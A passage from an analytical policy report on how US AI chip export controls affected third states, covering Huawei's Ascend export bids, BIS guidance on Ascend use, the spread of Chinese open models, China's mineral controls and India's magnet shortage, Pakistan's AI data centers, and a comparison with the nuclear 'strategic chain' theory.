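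Most of those customers are in China, where demand exceeded supply. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the price of one version of the 950 rose from around 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during the year. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of another version, the 950DT, by 60 percent. The AI company DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DT chips at one data center in Inner Mongolia. A few days after the Straits Times report, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling the chips outside China.

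Huawei can't easily make more chips because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls cut off the supply in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls are therefore a large part of the reason Huawei has so little to sell to third states.

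The warning may prove more accurate in the long run. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be well behind Nvidia, but enough to supply many foreign governments. Even in 2026, Huawei was looking for a politically valuable deal and could have found a few thousand chips for one.

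### Offers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Egypt

In mid-2025, Huawei offered the Ascend 910B, an older chip, to possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* puts the quantity in the low thousands. TrendForce reports that some possible buyers, including an AI university in Abu Dhabi, showed little interest, while Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority seemed more receptive. None of the talks had produced a deal at that point.

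In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister spoke about using Huawei's chips for a national AI project, but her office retracted the remarks. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Huawei became more ambitious in 2026. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June the head of its Latin American cloud business discussed using Ascend chips in the region. In August its bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government became public. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) describes an offer of 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and another 600 chips for running them, to be ready within twelve months. If all 2,008 were 950s, they would amount to about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Under the diffusion rule's exception for small orders, a single Egyptian company could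 have imported more than that from Nvidia every year without a license.

Huawei's bid in Egypt was small, but it would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centers (Pixel Magazine 2026, *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington*). The State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September and agreed with his host to expand cooperation on AI. According to Lee, however, the big technology deal went to Washington (2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

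Malaysia came closer to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Ascend chips for a project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) adds that the chip was the 910C and that nobody had signed anything. At that point, no foreign government had openly picked Chinese AI chips over American ones.

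The table sets these offers beside the American rules at the time.

| Possible buyer | Huawei's product | Did local companies need a US license for H100s? | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2025 | 910B | Yes | Little interest |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | 910B | Yes | Some interest, no deal |
| Thailand, 2025 | 910B | No | Unclear |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 950 and possibly 910B | Yes, through D:4 | The main deal went to American companies |
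| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C | No | Leaning towards Huawei, no contract |

If US limits drove buyers to Huawei, the UAE should have been more interested in its chips than Malaysia, whose companies did not yet need licenses. Malaysia said it wanted more control over national data. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks, quoted by Bloomberg, who said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Malaysian officials may also have considered the license requirement that Washington had drafted for their country in 2025, since a buyer who fears a future limit has some reason to find a second supplier early.

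Egypt fits the warning better because it did need a license. But its main gain from Huawei's bid seems to have been a better American offer. Something similar may have happened in the Gulf. In July 2025, the Commerce Department had not yet approved the chips promised during President Trump's visit, and officials who favored those deals saw Huawei's export efforts as another reason to go ahead (Advisor Perspectives 2025). Huawei can therefore affect American policy without selling any chips, so a government has reason to invite a Huawei bid even if it doesn't plan to accept it.

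### The US guidance on using Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS also warned that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips, anywhere in the world, risks breaking US export law (*Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, 2025).

Huawei sends its chip design to a factory, which makes the chip and ships it back. BIS thinks it likely that the designers used American software, that the factory used equipment based on American technology, or both. In that case, each step probably required a US license. Unless someone obtained those licenses, making the chip involved a violation.

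General Prohibition 10, an existing provision of the export regulations, also makes customers liable. It bars anyone from buying, using, storing, financing or servicing an item covered by US export law if they know about a violation connected with it. By announcing that it presumes a violation, BIS made it much harder for buyers to claim they didn't know. A ministry in Riyadh that had no part in making an Ascend chip could break US law by using it.

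BIS advised buyers to ask their supplier to confirm that the necessary licenses existed, which Huawei would struggle to do. It promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says that the prohibitions also cover non-American companies, and that none of the usual license exceptions for advanced chips apply. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, described the effect on the chips as "radioactive".

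The penalties include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges is the most serious for a foreign data center company, because it could no longer buy American chips or the many other products that US export law covers. A Gulf company with a license for 35,000 Nvidia GB300s would risk that supply for a few thousand much weaker chips.

The same presumption would probably apply to the Ascend 950, which Huawei released after the guidance. The 950 is not on BIS's list, but BIS described the list as illustrative. The chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 8,000, well above the control threshold of 4,800.

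The threat of US penalties makes Huawei's poor export record harder to interpret. Buyers may not have wanted Ascend chips, or they may have wanted them but feared the penalties, and Huawei had few to sell in any case. If fear was the main reason, US limits could have created demand for Chinese chips that the threats then suppressed. Malaysia would have been a useful test, because no government had yet openly defied the US guidance.

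The quality of Huawei's chips was also a drawback. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000. At those prices, the 950DT delivers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some ways of running a trained model. Huawei's software is also less mature. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run.

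### Renting from a Chinese cloud

Huawei also began renting out clusters of Ascend 950s to customers outside China on November 30, 2026, two months after it started doing so at home, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting suits a company short of chips because it keeps the hardware and can give the capacity to Chinese customers if foreign ones don't appear.

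Huawei's cloud chief announced the launch timetable in September, well before the Commerce Department announced the November 2026 rule. The launch therefore does not appear to have been a response to the rule, though it came eleven days after the rule took effect. The rule might still bring the service customers.

Those customers would face some legal risk. BIS's Huawei guidance covers using the chips as well as selling them. An Indonesian company that trained a model on rented Ascends would arguably be using them. A startup with no American business might accept that risk, but a bank with a branch in New York probably would not.

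Other Chinese cloud companies can't easily fill the gap with American hardware, because US rules restrict their access to it abroad too. Chinese cloud companies that want to grow abroad without smuggled chips will increasingly depend on the same limited Ascend production.

### Why Chinese models spread

Open-weight models have no such supply problem, because any number of people can copy a model once its developer publishes it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model came close to the best American models of the time at much lower cost, and it made Chinese open models famous worldwide. Alibaba's Qwen family became a common starting point for developers adapting a model to their own language or purpose.

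Market share estimates suggest that adoption of DeepSeek varied widely between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had more than half the market in Belarus, about half in Cuba and over 40 percent in Russia. Its share was between a tenth and a seventh in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda, and small in North America and most of Europe. These figures include people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how many organizations download a model and run it themselves.

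The figures for Belarus, Cuba and Russia are weak evidence that the chip limits pushed users towards DeepSeek. BIS normally refuses to license AI chips to these arms-embargoed states, but the main American AI companies don't offer their chatbots there either. People there use DeepSeek because it is free and available, and would have the same reason to use it even if Nvidia chips were easy to get. In Ethiopia and Uganda, companies needed no American license for the chips during 2025, so price is the more likely explanation for DeepSeek's use.

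In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that scarce compute itself makes open models attractive. A country that cannot train its own model can download an open one small enough for ordinary servers and adapt it. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. He expects that if countries short of compute cannot get leading models openly, demand will move to less visible channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation.

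The argument explains the appeal of open models better than it explains any effect of US limits. Most of the countries without AI chips in 2024 had faced no US limit on buying them; they lacked money, reliable electricity or customers. As evidence of displaced demand, Gomes also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, but this shows how much buyers wanted American chips even when they couldn't get them legally.

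Two choices by states with good access to compute are more informative. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a national research program, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on the Chinese model Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. It chose Qwen for its ability in the region's languages, and the new version was small enough to run on a good laptop.

The university in Abu Dhabi that showed little interest in Huawei's chips did use a Chinese model, Qwen. In September 2025, the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen that ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. In this case, the Chinese model and the American chips were complements, so a limit on the chips would have made Qwen less useful too.

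In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign governments' access to two of Anthropic's models. That probably gave them a stronger reason to use open models, since no one can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. For the same reason, China gains less influence from a download than it would from a data center full of Huawei equipment, which needs Chinese parts and engineers for years.

### Looking for an effect

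The diffusion rule provides little evidence on whether US limits pushed third states towards Chinese chips and models, although people often cite it. BIS dropped the rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, as Kharon noted, so its limits never stopped a shipment. It could have affected buyers only through their expectations during the four months between its publication and withdrawal.

The expectation of limits could also have helped the US, because a company that expected them to start on May 15, 2025, had good reason to order Nvidia chips before then. That may have been one reason Malaysia's chip imports surged in early 2025. A company planning for 2027 might have approached Huawei instead. The Malaysian deputy minister's remarks came within days of the rule's withdrawal, so any plan behind them must have been made while the limit still looked likely. Her remarks are the best candidate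 for a case where expected limits pushed a buyer towards Huawei, but her office retracted them.

The timing is especially misleading for models. DeepSeek released R1 one week after BIS issued the diffusion rule, so a graph of Chinese models' popularity would turn sharply upward then, as if the limits had pushed countries towards them. At the end of that month, India's electronics minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. He was responding to worries about sending Indian data to China, and India did not yet have a shortage of chips.

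A government can also respond to limits by building its own compute. India's plan for its own GPU, which an official linked to US controls, would reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia without sending any business to Huawei.

The October 2023 license requirement, which covered the Gulf states but not India, is a better test because BIS enforced it. It also outlasted the diffusion rule, as the law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) notes. Three years later, neither the Gulf states nor India had made a confirmed purchase of Ascend chips, and the UAE's leading AI company had given up its Huawei equipment. This is fairly good evidence that slow licensing did not drive the Gulf to Chinese hardware. It is weaker evidence about the effect of refusing licenses outright, because Gulf buyers had reason to expect licenses eventually.

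A sound comparison would follow two groups of similar countries, only one of which came under a limit, and measure the Chinese share of the compute each group buys or rents:

Effect of the limit = change in the limited group − change in the other group

For example, suppose that after November 2026 the Chinese share rose from zero to 10 percent in Thailand and from zero to 8 percent in the Philippines, which the new rule does not name. The limit could then account for about 2 percentage points of Thailand's rise. Someone who looked only at Thailand would attribute all 10 points to the limit.

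The comparison also has to allow for how BIS chose the countries. Those with a high risk of diversion tend to have close business ties to China, so Chinese suppliers might have gained ground there anyway. Figures from before the rule would show whether those suppliers were already doing better in Thailand than in the Philippines. Researchers would also need to know how many chips Huawei had available for export, and to count American cloud companies' sales. A Thai firm that can't get a license may well rent from Amazon. The limit would then hurt a local competitor of Amazon's, while American companies kept the business and Washington kept its influence.

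None of these figures exist yet for the November 2026 rule, which has been in force for less than three weeks. Large data centers take a year or more to plan and build, so the first useful evidence is likely to be contracts that companies sign in 2027. Malaysia could decide on its national AI project sooner. But it was already leaning towards Huawei two months before the rule, so a Huawei contract would not be good evidence that the license requirement caused the choice.

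## Did the reactions of China and Pakistan carry the effects further?

US chip controls do not seem to have set off a strategic chain in which China retaliates in ways that harm India and other third states, and Pakistan then responds to whatever India has gained or built. China did retaliate, mainly by restricting mineral exports, but the restriction that left Indian manufacturers short of magnets in 2025 was a response to American tariffs. Pakistan has been buying American chips and opening data centers, apparently for reasons that have little to do with India's access to chips.

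### Which US acts did China answer?

China has a strong position in minerals, much as the United States has in AI chips. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors and military equipment, and several of the 17 rare earths are used in small, powerful magnets. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's blog post *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

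In July 2023, China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium. Three days earlier, after urging from Washington, the Netherlands had published limits on exports of chipmaking machines. China was therefore probably responding to chip controls, although the latest one came from the Netherlands rather than the United States.

The clearest response to a US chip control came on December 3, 2024, the day after BIS tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. China promised stricter checks on graphite exports to the United States and stopped allowing exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials there "in principle," in the words of Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate clause banned exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses)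 to American military users.

China's next move, in April 2025, was to require export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) attributes this move to a different cause, US tariffs. The requirement covered exports to every country, so it also affected factories in India.

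Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, says in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that China's export controls mainly protect national security and help prevent international instability. China could have had that aim and still chosen the timing as retaliation. The dates are better evidence of what provoked each measure than the official purpose is, but except for April 2025 they are only circumstantial.

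### The affiliates rule and China's October 2025 controls

On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, to their affiliates. The list includes Huawei. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary generally escaped the restrictions unless BIS had listed it too. Under the new rule, the restrictions automatically cover any company that is at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

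BIS adds the owners' shares together. If one listed Chinese company owned 30 percent of a Malaysian chip packager and another owned 25 percent, the total would be 55 percent, and the packager would face the same restrictions as its owners. The rule applied to many kinds of goods besides chips, although many Chinese chip companies are on the list.

China announced its widest mineral controls less than two weeks later. They added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment, battery materials and some industrial diamonds. Much like the US foreign direct product rule for chips, they also covered goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. A Japanese company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to a German customer because the magnet inside contained Chinese rare earths.

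The affiliates rule is the most likely trigger for China's October rare earth controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its measure for a year. Both later extended their suspensions to January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments evidently treated the measures as a pair in their negotiations. This is weaker evidence about why China adopted its controls, because the truce also covered tariffs and other disputes.

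BIS expected the first year of suspension to save exporters only 245 license applications. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because an exporter that stops selling to a doubtful customer never files an application.

### What was suspended in December 2026?

The table shows where these measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Probable cause | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licenses for gallium and germanium, 2023 | Chip controls, including Dutch ones | In force |
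| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 2024 | US chip controls | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users, 2024 | US chip controls | In force |
| Chinese licenses for seven rare earths, April 2025 | US tariffs | In force |
| Chinese restrictions on 16 and 11 US entities, April 2025 | US tariffs, judging by the date | Suspended for two months from November 10, 2026 |
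| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | – | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese controls of October 2025 | The affiliates rule | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

The two groups of American entities are on separate lists. China had barred exports of dual-use goods to the group of 16, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The group of 11 is on China's "unreliable entity list", and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with them.

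China's reaction to the November 2026 rule suggests that a new chip control doesn't automatically lead to a new mineral control. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that the summit didn't change tariffs. Yet five days later, China extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States.

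Zhou called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". China may also have wanted to keep the ban available as a threat, since it can restore the ban at the end of January by letting the suspension expire. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who count the new US chip curbs among the threats to the truce. The American affiliates rule will also return in January unless BIS acts again, so both governments have an early deadline to settle or resume the dispute.

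### India's shortage of magnets

The rare-earth licenses of April 2025 hit India hard because it had few other suppliers and little in stock. China supplies 80 to 90 percent of India's rare-earth magnets and related materials, according to Business Standard. Jeffrey Bean, of the think tank ORF America, told the magazine that India's dependence on China for rare earths and other critical minerals was probably well above 90 percent. When the restrictions began, Indian companies had enough magnets for two or three weeks, according to *Coming to grips with rare earths* (2026), an Indian article.

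In May 2025, China's magnet exports to India fell to their lowest level in five years. Electric vehicle makers there faced production delays because their motors depend on these magnets. Carmakers around the world also slowed or stopped production for lack of magnets, and the price of neodymium, a metal used to make them, rose several-fold outside China. The Indian figures show how exposed the industry was, but not how many vehicles it failed to build.

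China later resumed magnet exports to India but required Indian companies to certify that they would not send the materials on to the United States. The companies complied, so India was now helping to enforce a Chinese control against the United States, much as Malaysia has to help keep American chips from China. An Indian manufacturer that buys Chinese magnets and American chips may have to make promises to both governments about its customers.

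The truce made trade easier, but exporters of the seven rare earths still need a license for each case. Hindustan Times' *Not an embargo* (2026) calls licensing a more powerful tool than a blockade. A government can delay a license or attach conditions to it without announcing a ban, as buyers of American chips in the Gulf also found.

### India's response to the shortage

India has the third-largest rare-earth reserves in the world but can't refine enough of them. Hindustan Times traces the problem to monazite, the mineral that contains both India's rare earths and radioactive thorium. The government has offered 72.8 billion rupees, about $764 million, to companies that build magnet factories. That is more than the $500 million it set aside for AI computing.

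The scheme is meant to support five producers with a combined capacity of 6,000 tonnes a year, but companies have been slow to commit. In late June 2026 the government postponed the deadline for bids a second time. By August it had received 15 bids, according to *L&T plans to manufacture rare-earth magnets in India to challenge China’s dominance* (2026). The engineering company Larsen & Toubro was preparing another but still needed a partner that knew how to make the magnets. Subsidies do not quickly provide that expertise, most of which is in China.

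The shortage changed how Indian officials talk about foreign suppliers. Business Standard's *Rare-earth magnet issue showed how a country can hold us to ransom* (2026) reported that Tarun Kapoor, an adviser to the prime minister, said in September 2026 that it had shown how one country can hold India to ransom. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, had used similar language when India joined Pax Silica in February, saying that the two countries were rejecting "weaponised dependency". China's control thus gave Washington, presumably without China intending it, a good argument for bringing India into its own supply network.

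Some Indian companies have moved closer to China instead. The electric scooter maker Ather and two parts suppliers planned to set up purchasing teams in China to get better prices and steadier supplies, according to *嘴上喊着不能依赖中国，印度车企来华抢稀土磁体* (星辰失控者, 2026), a self-published Chinese post that cites the Indian newspaper Mint. The post is a weak source and mocks India, but the plan makes commercial sense because companies that need magnets next month can't wait for a factory that India may have in several years.

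Bean is also skeptical of the national programs, and expects most of them to fail if every country tries to build its own refining industry. The same objection applies to national AI chips, since a factory needs customers far beyond its home market to cover its costs.

India's worst shortage came from the tariff dispute and could have happened even if Washington had never restricted AI chips. China's mineral controls most closely tied to chips seem to have done India much less harm. The 2024 ban applied to exports to the United States, and China paused the October 2025 controls within weeks.

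### Pakistan's access to American chips

Pakistani companies need a US license for AI chips, but they can still get the chips. Mehwish Salman Ali, chief executive of the Pakistani data center company Data Vault, said in Dawn's *Pakistan’s AI potential being unlocked with local data centre* (2025) that the company had obtained more than 3,000 GPUs. She said Pakistan was on a "restricted list" and nobody there could normally buy such chips legally. She said Data Vault had succeeded because it had passed strict checks and received "official and special" approval from Nvidia.

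This account overstates the legal barrier. BIS reviews applications for most Pakistani buyers with a presumption of approval, so the license requirement is not a ban. Nvidia's approval can't replace a license, and Ali did not mention one. BIS doesn't normally publish the licenses it grants, so the lack of a public record is not evidence that Data Vault broke the rules. Ali also had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it made her company the only one in Pakistan offering this service.

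The computing power of the purchase depends on which chips it included. Three thousand H100s would be about 6 percent of what the diffusion rule would have allowed Pakistan, while the same number of A100s would equal 950 H100s. By comparison, India's government program had more than 34,000 GPUs by May 2025.

Data Vault and the telecom company Telenor used the chips to launch Pakistan's first locally hosted AI cloud, according to Arab News' *Pakistan launches first locally hosted AI cloud* (2025). MEA Tech Watch's *Data Vault partners with US-based Rafay Systems to launch sovereign AI cloud* reports that Rafay, an American software company, provides Data Vault's system for sharing the chips among customers.

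The Pakistani state became a customer of Data Vault in July 2026, when its National Telecommunication Corporation, which runs government data centers, signed a three-year contract for Nvidia H200, A100 and B200 chips, APP reported in *NTC launches sovereign AI infrastructure with GPUaaS, MaaS*. All three chips are powerful enough to need a US license. APP described the hardware as "NVIDIA-licensed" but did not give the number of chips or mention an export license.

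The corporation plans to run Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi on these chips, alongside models from Meta and OpenAI. Its director, a retired general, said that local hardware would protect Pakistan's digital sovereignty and keep government data off public clouds.

### Chinese partners and larger plans

Pakistan opened a bigger site, Sky47, on July 24, 2026. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif thanked the Chinese company ZTE as its strategic technology partner, according to Geo News' *Pakistan's 'first-ever' Sky47 AI data centre inaugurated* (2026). Mari Energies, a Pakistani energy group, owns most of the company behind the site. Bilal (2026), in *PM Shehbaz Launches Pakistan's First AI-Ready Data Center Campus*, describes the site as a place where ministries, banks, hospitals and telecom companies can keep their data inside the country.

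The Sky47 data center in Islamabad has an initial capacity of 8.5 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for about 5,700 H100s if the site held nothing else. This is less than 1 percent of the number that the planned data center at Jamnagar in India could hold. Pakistan Today's *PM inaugurates Sky47 data centre in Islamabad* (2026) mentions a second, 5-megawatt site at Port Qasim.

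ZTE's role is poor evidence that American limits pushed Pakistan toward Chinese AI chips. Press reports on Sky47 don't identify its chips, and a Chinese partner can supply the networks and servers for Nvidia chips. Huawei was also short of AI chips to export that year. Pakistan has bought Chinese telecom equipment for decades, so it had an obvious reason to work with ZTE whatever BIS did.

Pakistan's government also wants to depend less on American cloud companies. Axios' *Pakistan moves towards sovereign AI* (2026) describes a partnership with the Dfinity Foundation, which runs a network of independent servers, to host applications without relying on Amazon or Google. Dfinity says the design makes it harder for foreign governments to tamper with data. Dfinity is promoting its own product, but the stated worry is about who controls Pakistani data, and unlimited access to chips would not remove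 that worry.

In November 2026, Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said the government had committed $1 billion to AI, covering computing infrastructure, skills, innovation and internet connections. India's national AI program has a similar budget of $1.25 billion, but Pakistan's economy is much smaller. Khawaja also called for fair access to AI infrastructure for the Global South, according to The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026). She complained that rich countries set the rules without the others, but the report of her speech includes no complaint about India's easier access to chips.

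### Did Pakistan respond to India's access?

A search of recent English-language news found no official Pakistani statement that linked the country's AI plans to India's access to American chips or used that access to justify a chip purchase. The search did not cover Foreign Office statements, parliamentary records, the text of Pakistan's AI policy or the Urdu press, any of which may contain such a statement.

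Pakistani officials mentioned the May 2025 fighting with India when they talked about technology. At the Sky47 opening, which the army chief attended, Sharif cited it as proof that determination could achieve seemingly impossible goals. Khawaja said in November that the conflict had a significant cyber dimension. These remarks show that Pakistani leaders were thinking about India, but neither man linked Pakistan's purchases to India's chips.

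Pakistani commentators have also discussed AI as a strategic technology. *The Express Tribune* magazine's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and asks whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it. The essay gives a journalist's view and presents the problem mainly as dependence on powerful suppliers.

The timing is consistent with a reaction to India, since all the projects described above came after BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, which restored India's advantage over Pakistan days after the ceasefire. But many countries without a comparable rival also began building local AI clouds in that period. Showing that India's access was the cause would require more specific evidence, such as a budget request that mentioned Indian data centers or a purchase that the military justified by citing Indian compute.

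### How strong is the evidence for each step?

The evidence that US chip controls provoked Chinese mineral controls is fairly strong for December 2024 and weaker for July 2023. The affiliates rule explains the October 2025 controls better than chip controls alone do. China's restraint in November 2026 suggests that its response depends on the wider trade negotiations, though it could still retaliate in January.

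There is strong evidence that a Chinese countermeasure harmed India. But the harm came from the tariff dispute, so it is much stronger evidence that great-power trade conflicts hurt third states than that chip controls do so through China's reactions.

There is no direct evidence for the last step, that Pakistan reacted to India. The search was too narrow to rule this out, but Pakistan's known projects are small and have ordinary explanations, including a wish to keep sensitive data in the country.

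## Do chip controls spread through a chain as arsenal buildups do?

The idea of a strategic chain comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Einhorn and Sidhu developed it in *The Strategic Chain* (2017), through a 15-month project at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They brought former officials and scholars from the United States, China, India and Pakistan to workshops in Beijing, Doha and Washington to ask why none of the four countries would limit its weapons.

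Their answer begins with American long-range conventional weapons and missile defenses, which Chinese planners fear could destroy most of China's nuclear missiles and intercept the rest. China has therefore built missiles that are harder to find and put several warheads on some of them. To deter China, India is developing missiles that can reach the whole country. Pakistan sees India's missiles improving and assumes that India could use them against it.

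A state reacts to what it fears a weapon could do, so the chain of reactions continues even though American officials maintain that their missile defenses are not aimed at China's nuclear forces and would barely affect them. The participants suggested that Pakistan might not accept some limits unless India did, that India might first need restraint from China, and that China might need it from the United States.

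The real relationships are more complicated than a single chain. India responds to Pakistan as well as to China, and China has long helped Pakistan with its weapons. In *Striking Asymmetries*, a review of a book by the strategist Ashley Tellis, Sethi (2023) also links China's buildup directly to China's view of the American threat. According to an article in the online magazine South Asian Voices, anyone who looks only at India and Pakistan, or only at India and China, will misread both rivalries.

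### The chain in numbers

Some invented numbers show how the effect would travel. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of military strength. China matches half of that, India matches 40 percent of what China adds, and Pakistan matches 60 percent of what India adds:

- China: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- India: 50 × 0.4 = 20
- Pakistan: 20 × 0.6 = 12

Pakistan ends up with 12 more units because of an American decision that had nothing to do with Pakistan. If the United States had added only 50 units, Pakistan would have added 6. If China had ignored the American buildup, neither India nor Pakistan would have added any units because of it. The effect shrinks at each step because each state adds fewer units than the state it is responding to.

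A single rate for each state leaves out a lot. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that India's military spending had quadrupled since 1998 while Pakistan's had grown slowly, and argued that such asymmetries explained the rivalry better than classic arms race models. A poorer state can also respond with a different kind of weapon. Pakistan developed a short-range nuclear missile partly to counter Indian plans for a quick conventional attack, a response that would hardly show up in a comparison of budgets.

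### Domestic politics and prestige

The main doubt about the theory is that it may overstate how much foreign threats drive arsenals. Arsenals also grow because armed forces and weapons laboratories lobby for new programs, politicians win support by backing them, and nuclear weapons bring prestige. If Pakistan's arsenal in the example had grown by 30 units, with only 12 coming through the chain, American restraint could have prevented at most those 12. Someone who saw only that all four arsenals were growing could not tell how many of Pakistan's 30 units came through the chain.

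Einhorn and Sidhu accept part of this. They list domestic pressures, old conflicts and mistrust among the reasons for the lack of restraint, and present the chain as one neglected factor among several. Their evidence also includes exceptions. China has developed some nuclear technologies simply to master them, because its leaders believe a country with its history of foreign invasion must not fall behind. The rate on the link from Pakistan to India is about zero, because India has not responded to the pace at which Pakistan builds warheads.

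Scholars' accounts of their own countries' strategies are also weak evidence for a chain, because it is flattering to believe that one's own country only reacts to others. Einhorn and Sidhu asked a scholar from each country to describe its strategy, and the Indian and Pakistani contributors both called their own side's policy "reactive and defensive". The Indian contributor wrote that Pakistan's nuclear work in the 1980s forced India to respond, while the Pakistani contributor wrote that Pakistan was responding to India's nuclear test of 1974. The link between the United States and China has better support, because putting several warheads on one missile is a specific response to missile defenses.

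### What a chain needs

For an effect to pass down a chain, one state must acquire a capability that threatens a second, the second must react, and its reaction must threaten a third. Chip controls clearly produced a reaction from China, but they fit the rest of the pattern badly.

Unlike a new missile, which adds to US capabilities, an export control reduces China's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its October 2023 rule as a way to keep China from getting technology to modernize its military. If the controls work, China's armed forces have less compute than they otherwise would, which should make India safer. At the invented rates above, a control that reduced China's strength by 100 units would let India manage with 40 fewer units and Pakistan with 24 fewer. Taken literally, the chain theory predicts that chip controls would calm South Asia. India has shown no sign of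 relaxing, perhaps because governments find it easier to start weapons programs than to stop them.

A Chinese strategist could fairly argue that denying China chips threatens it too. If the American military has better AI and China can't get the chips to catch up, China is weaker by comparison even though the United States has added no weapons. But while that gives China a reason to fear the United States, India has no new reason to fear China.

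China reacted in both of the ways that Einhorn and Sidhu describe, "countervailing or imitative." It countered by restricting mineral exports. It imitated by developing its own AI chips and by writing rules similar to the American rules for foreign-made chips, but for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. China wanted its own chip industry before the AI chip controls. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), an article on how states use economic networks to coerce others, an earlier American ban on supplying the Chinese telecom company ZTE seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

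It is much harder to show that these reactions threatened anyone further along the chain. India's magnet shortage came from the tariff dispute, Huawei has few AI chips to spare, and there is no direct evidence that Pakistan has reacted to India's chips.

### A hub with spokes

One way to test for a chain is to ask whether India would still have been affected if China had not reacted. In the nuclear example, removing China's reaction also removes India's 20 units and Pakistan's 12, but with chips it changes almost nothing. BIS put India under a limit of about 50,000 H100s by regulation in January 2025, and it could have done so even if China had never restricted gallium. The timing doesn't look like a chain either. A chain takes time because each government has to notice what another has done and decide how to respond, but BIS set limits for about 120 countries on the same day.

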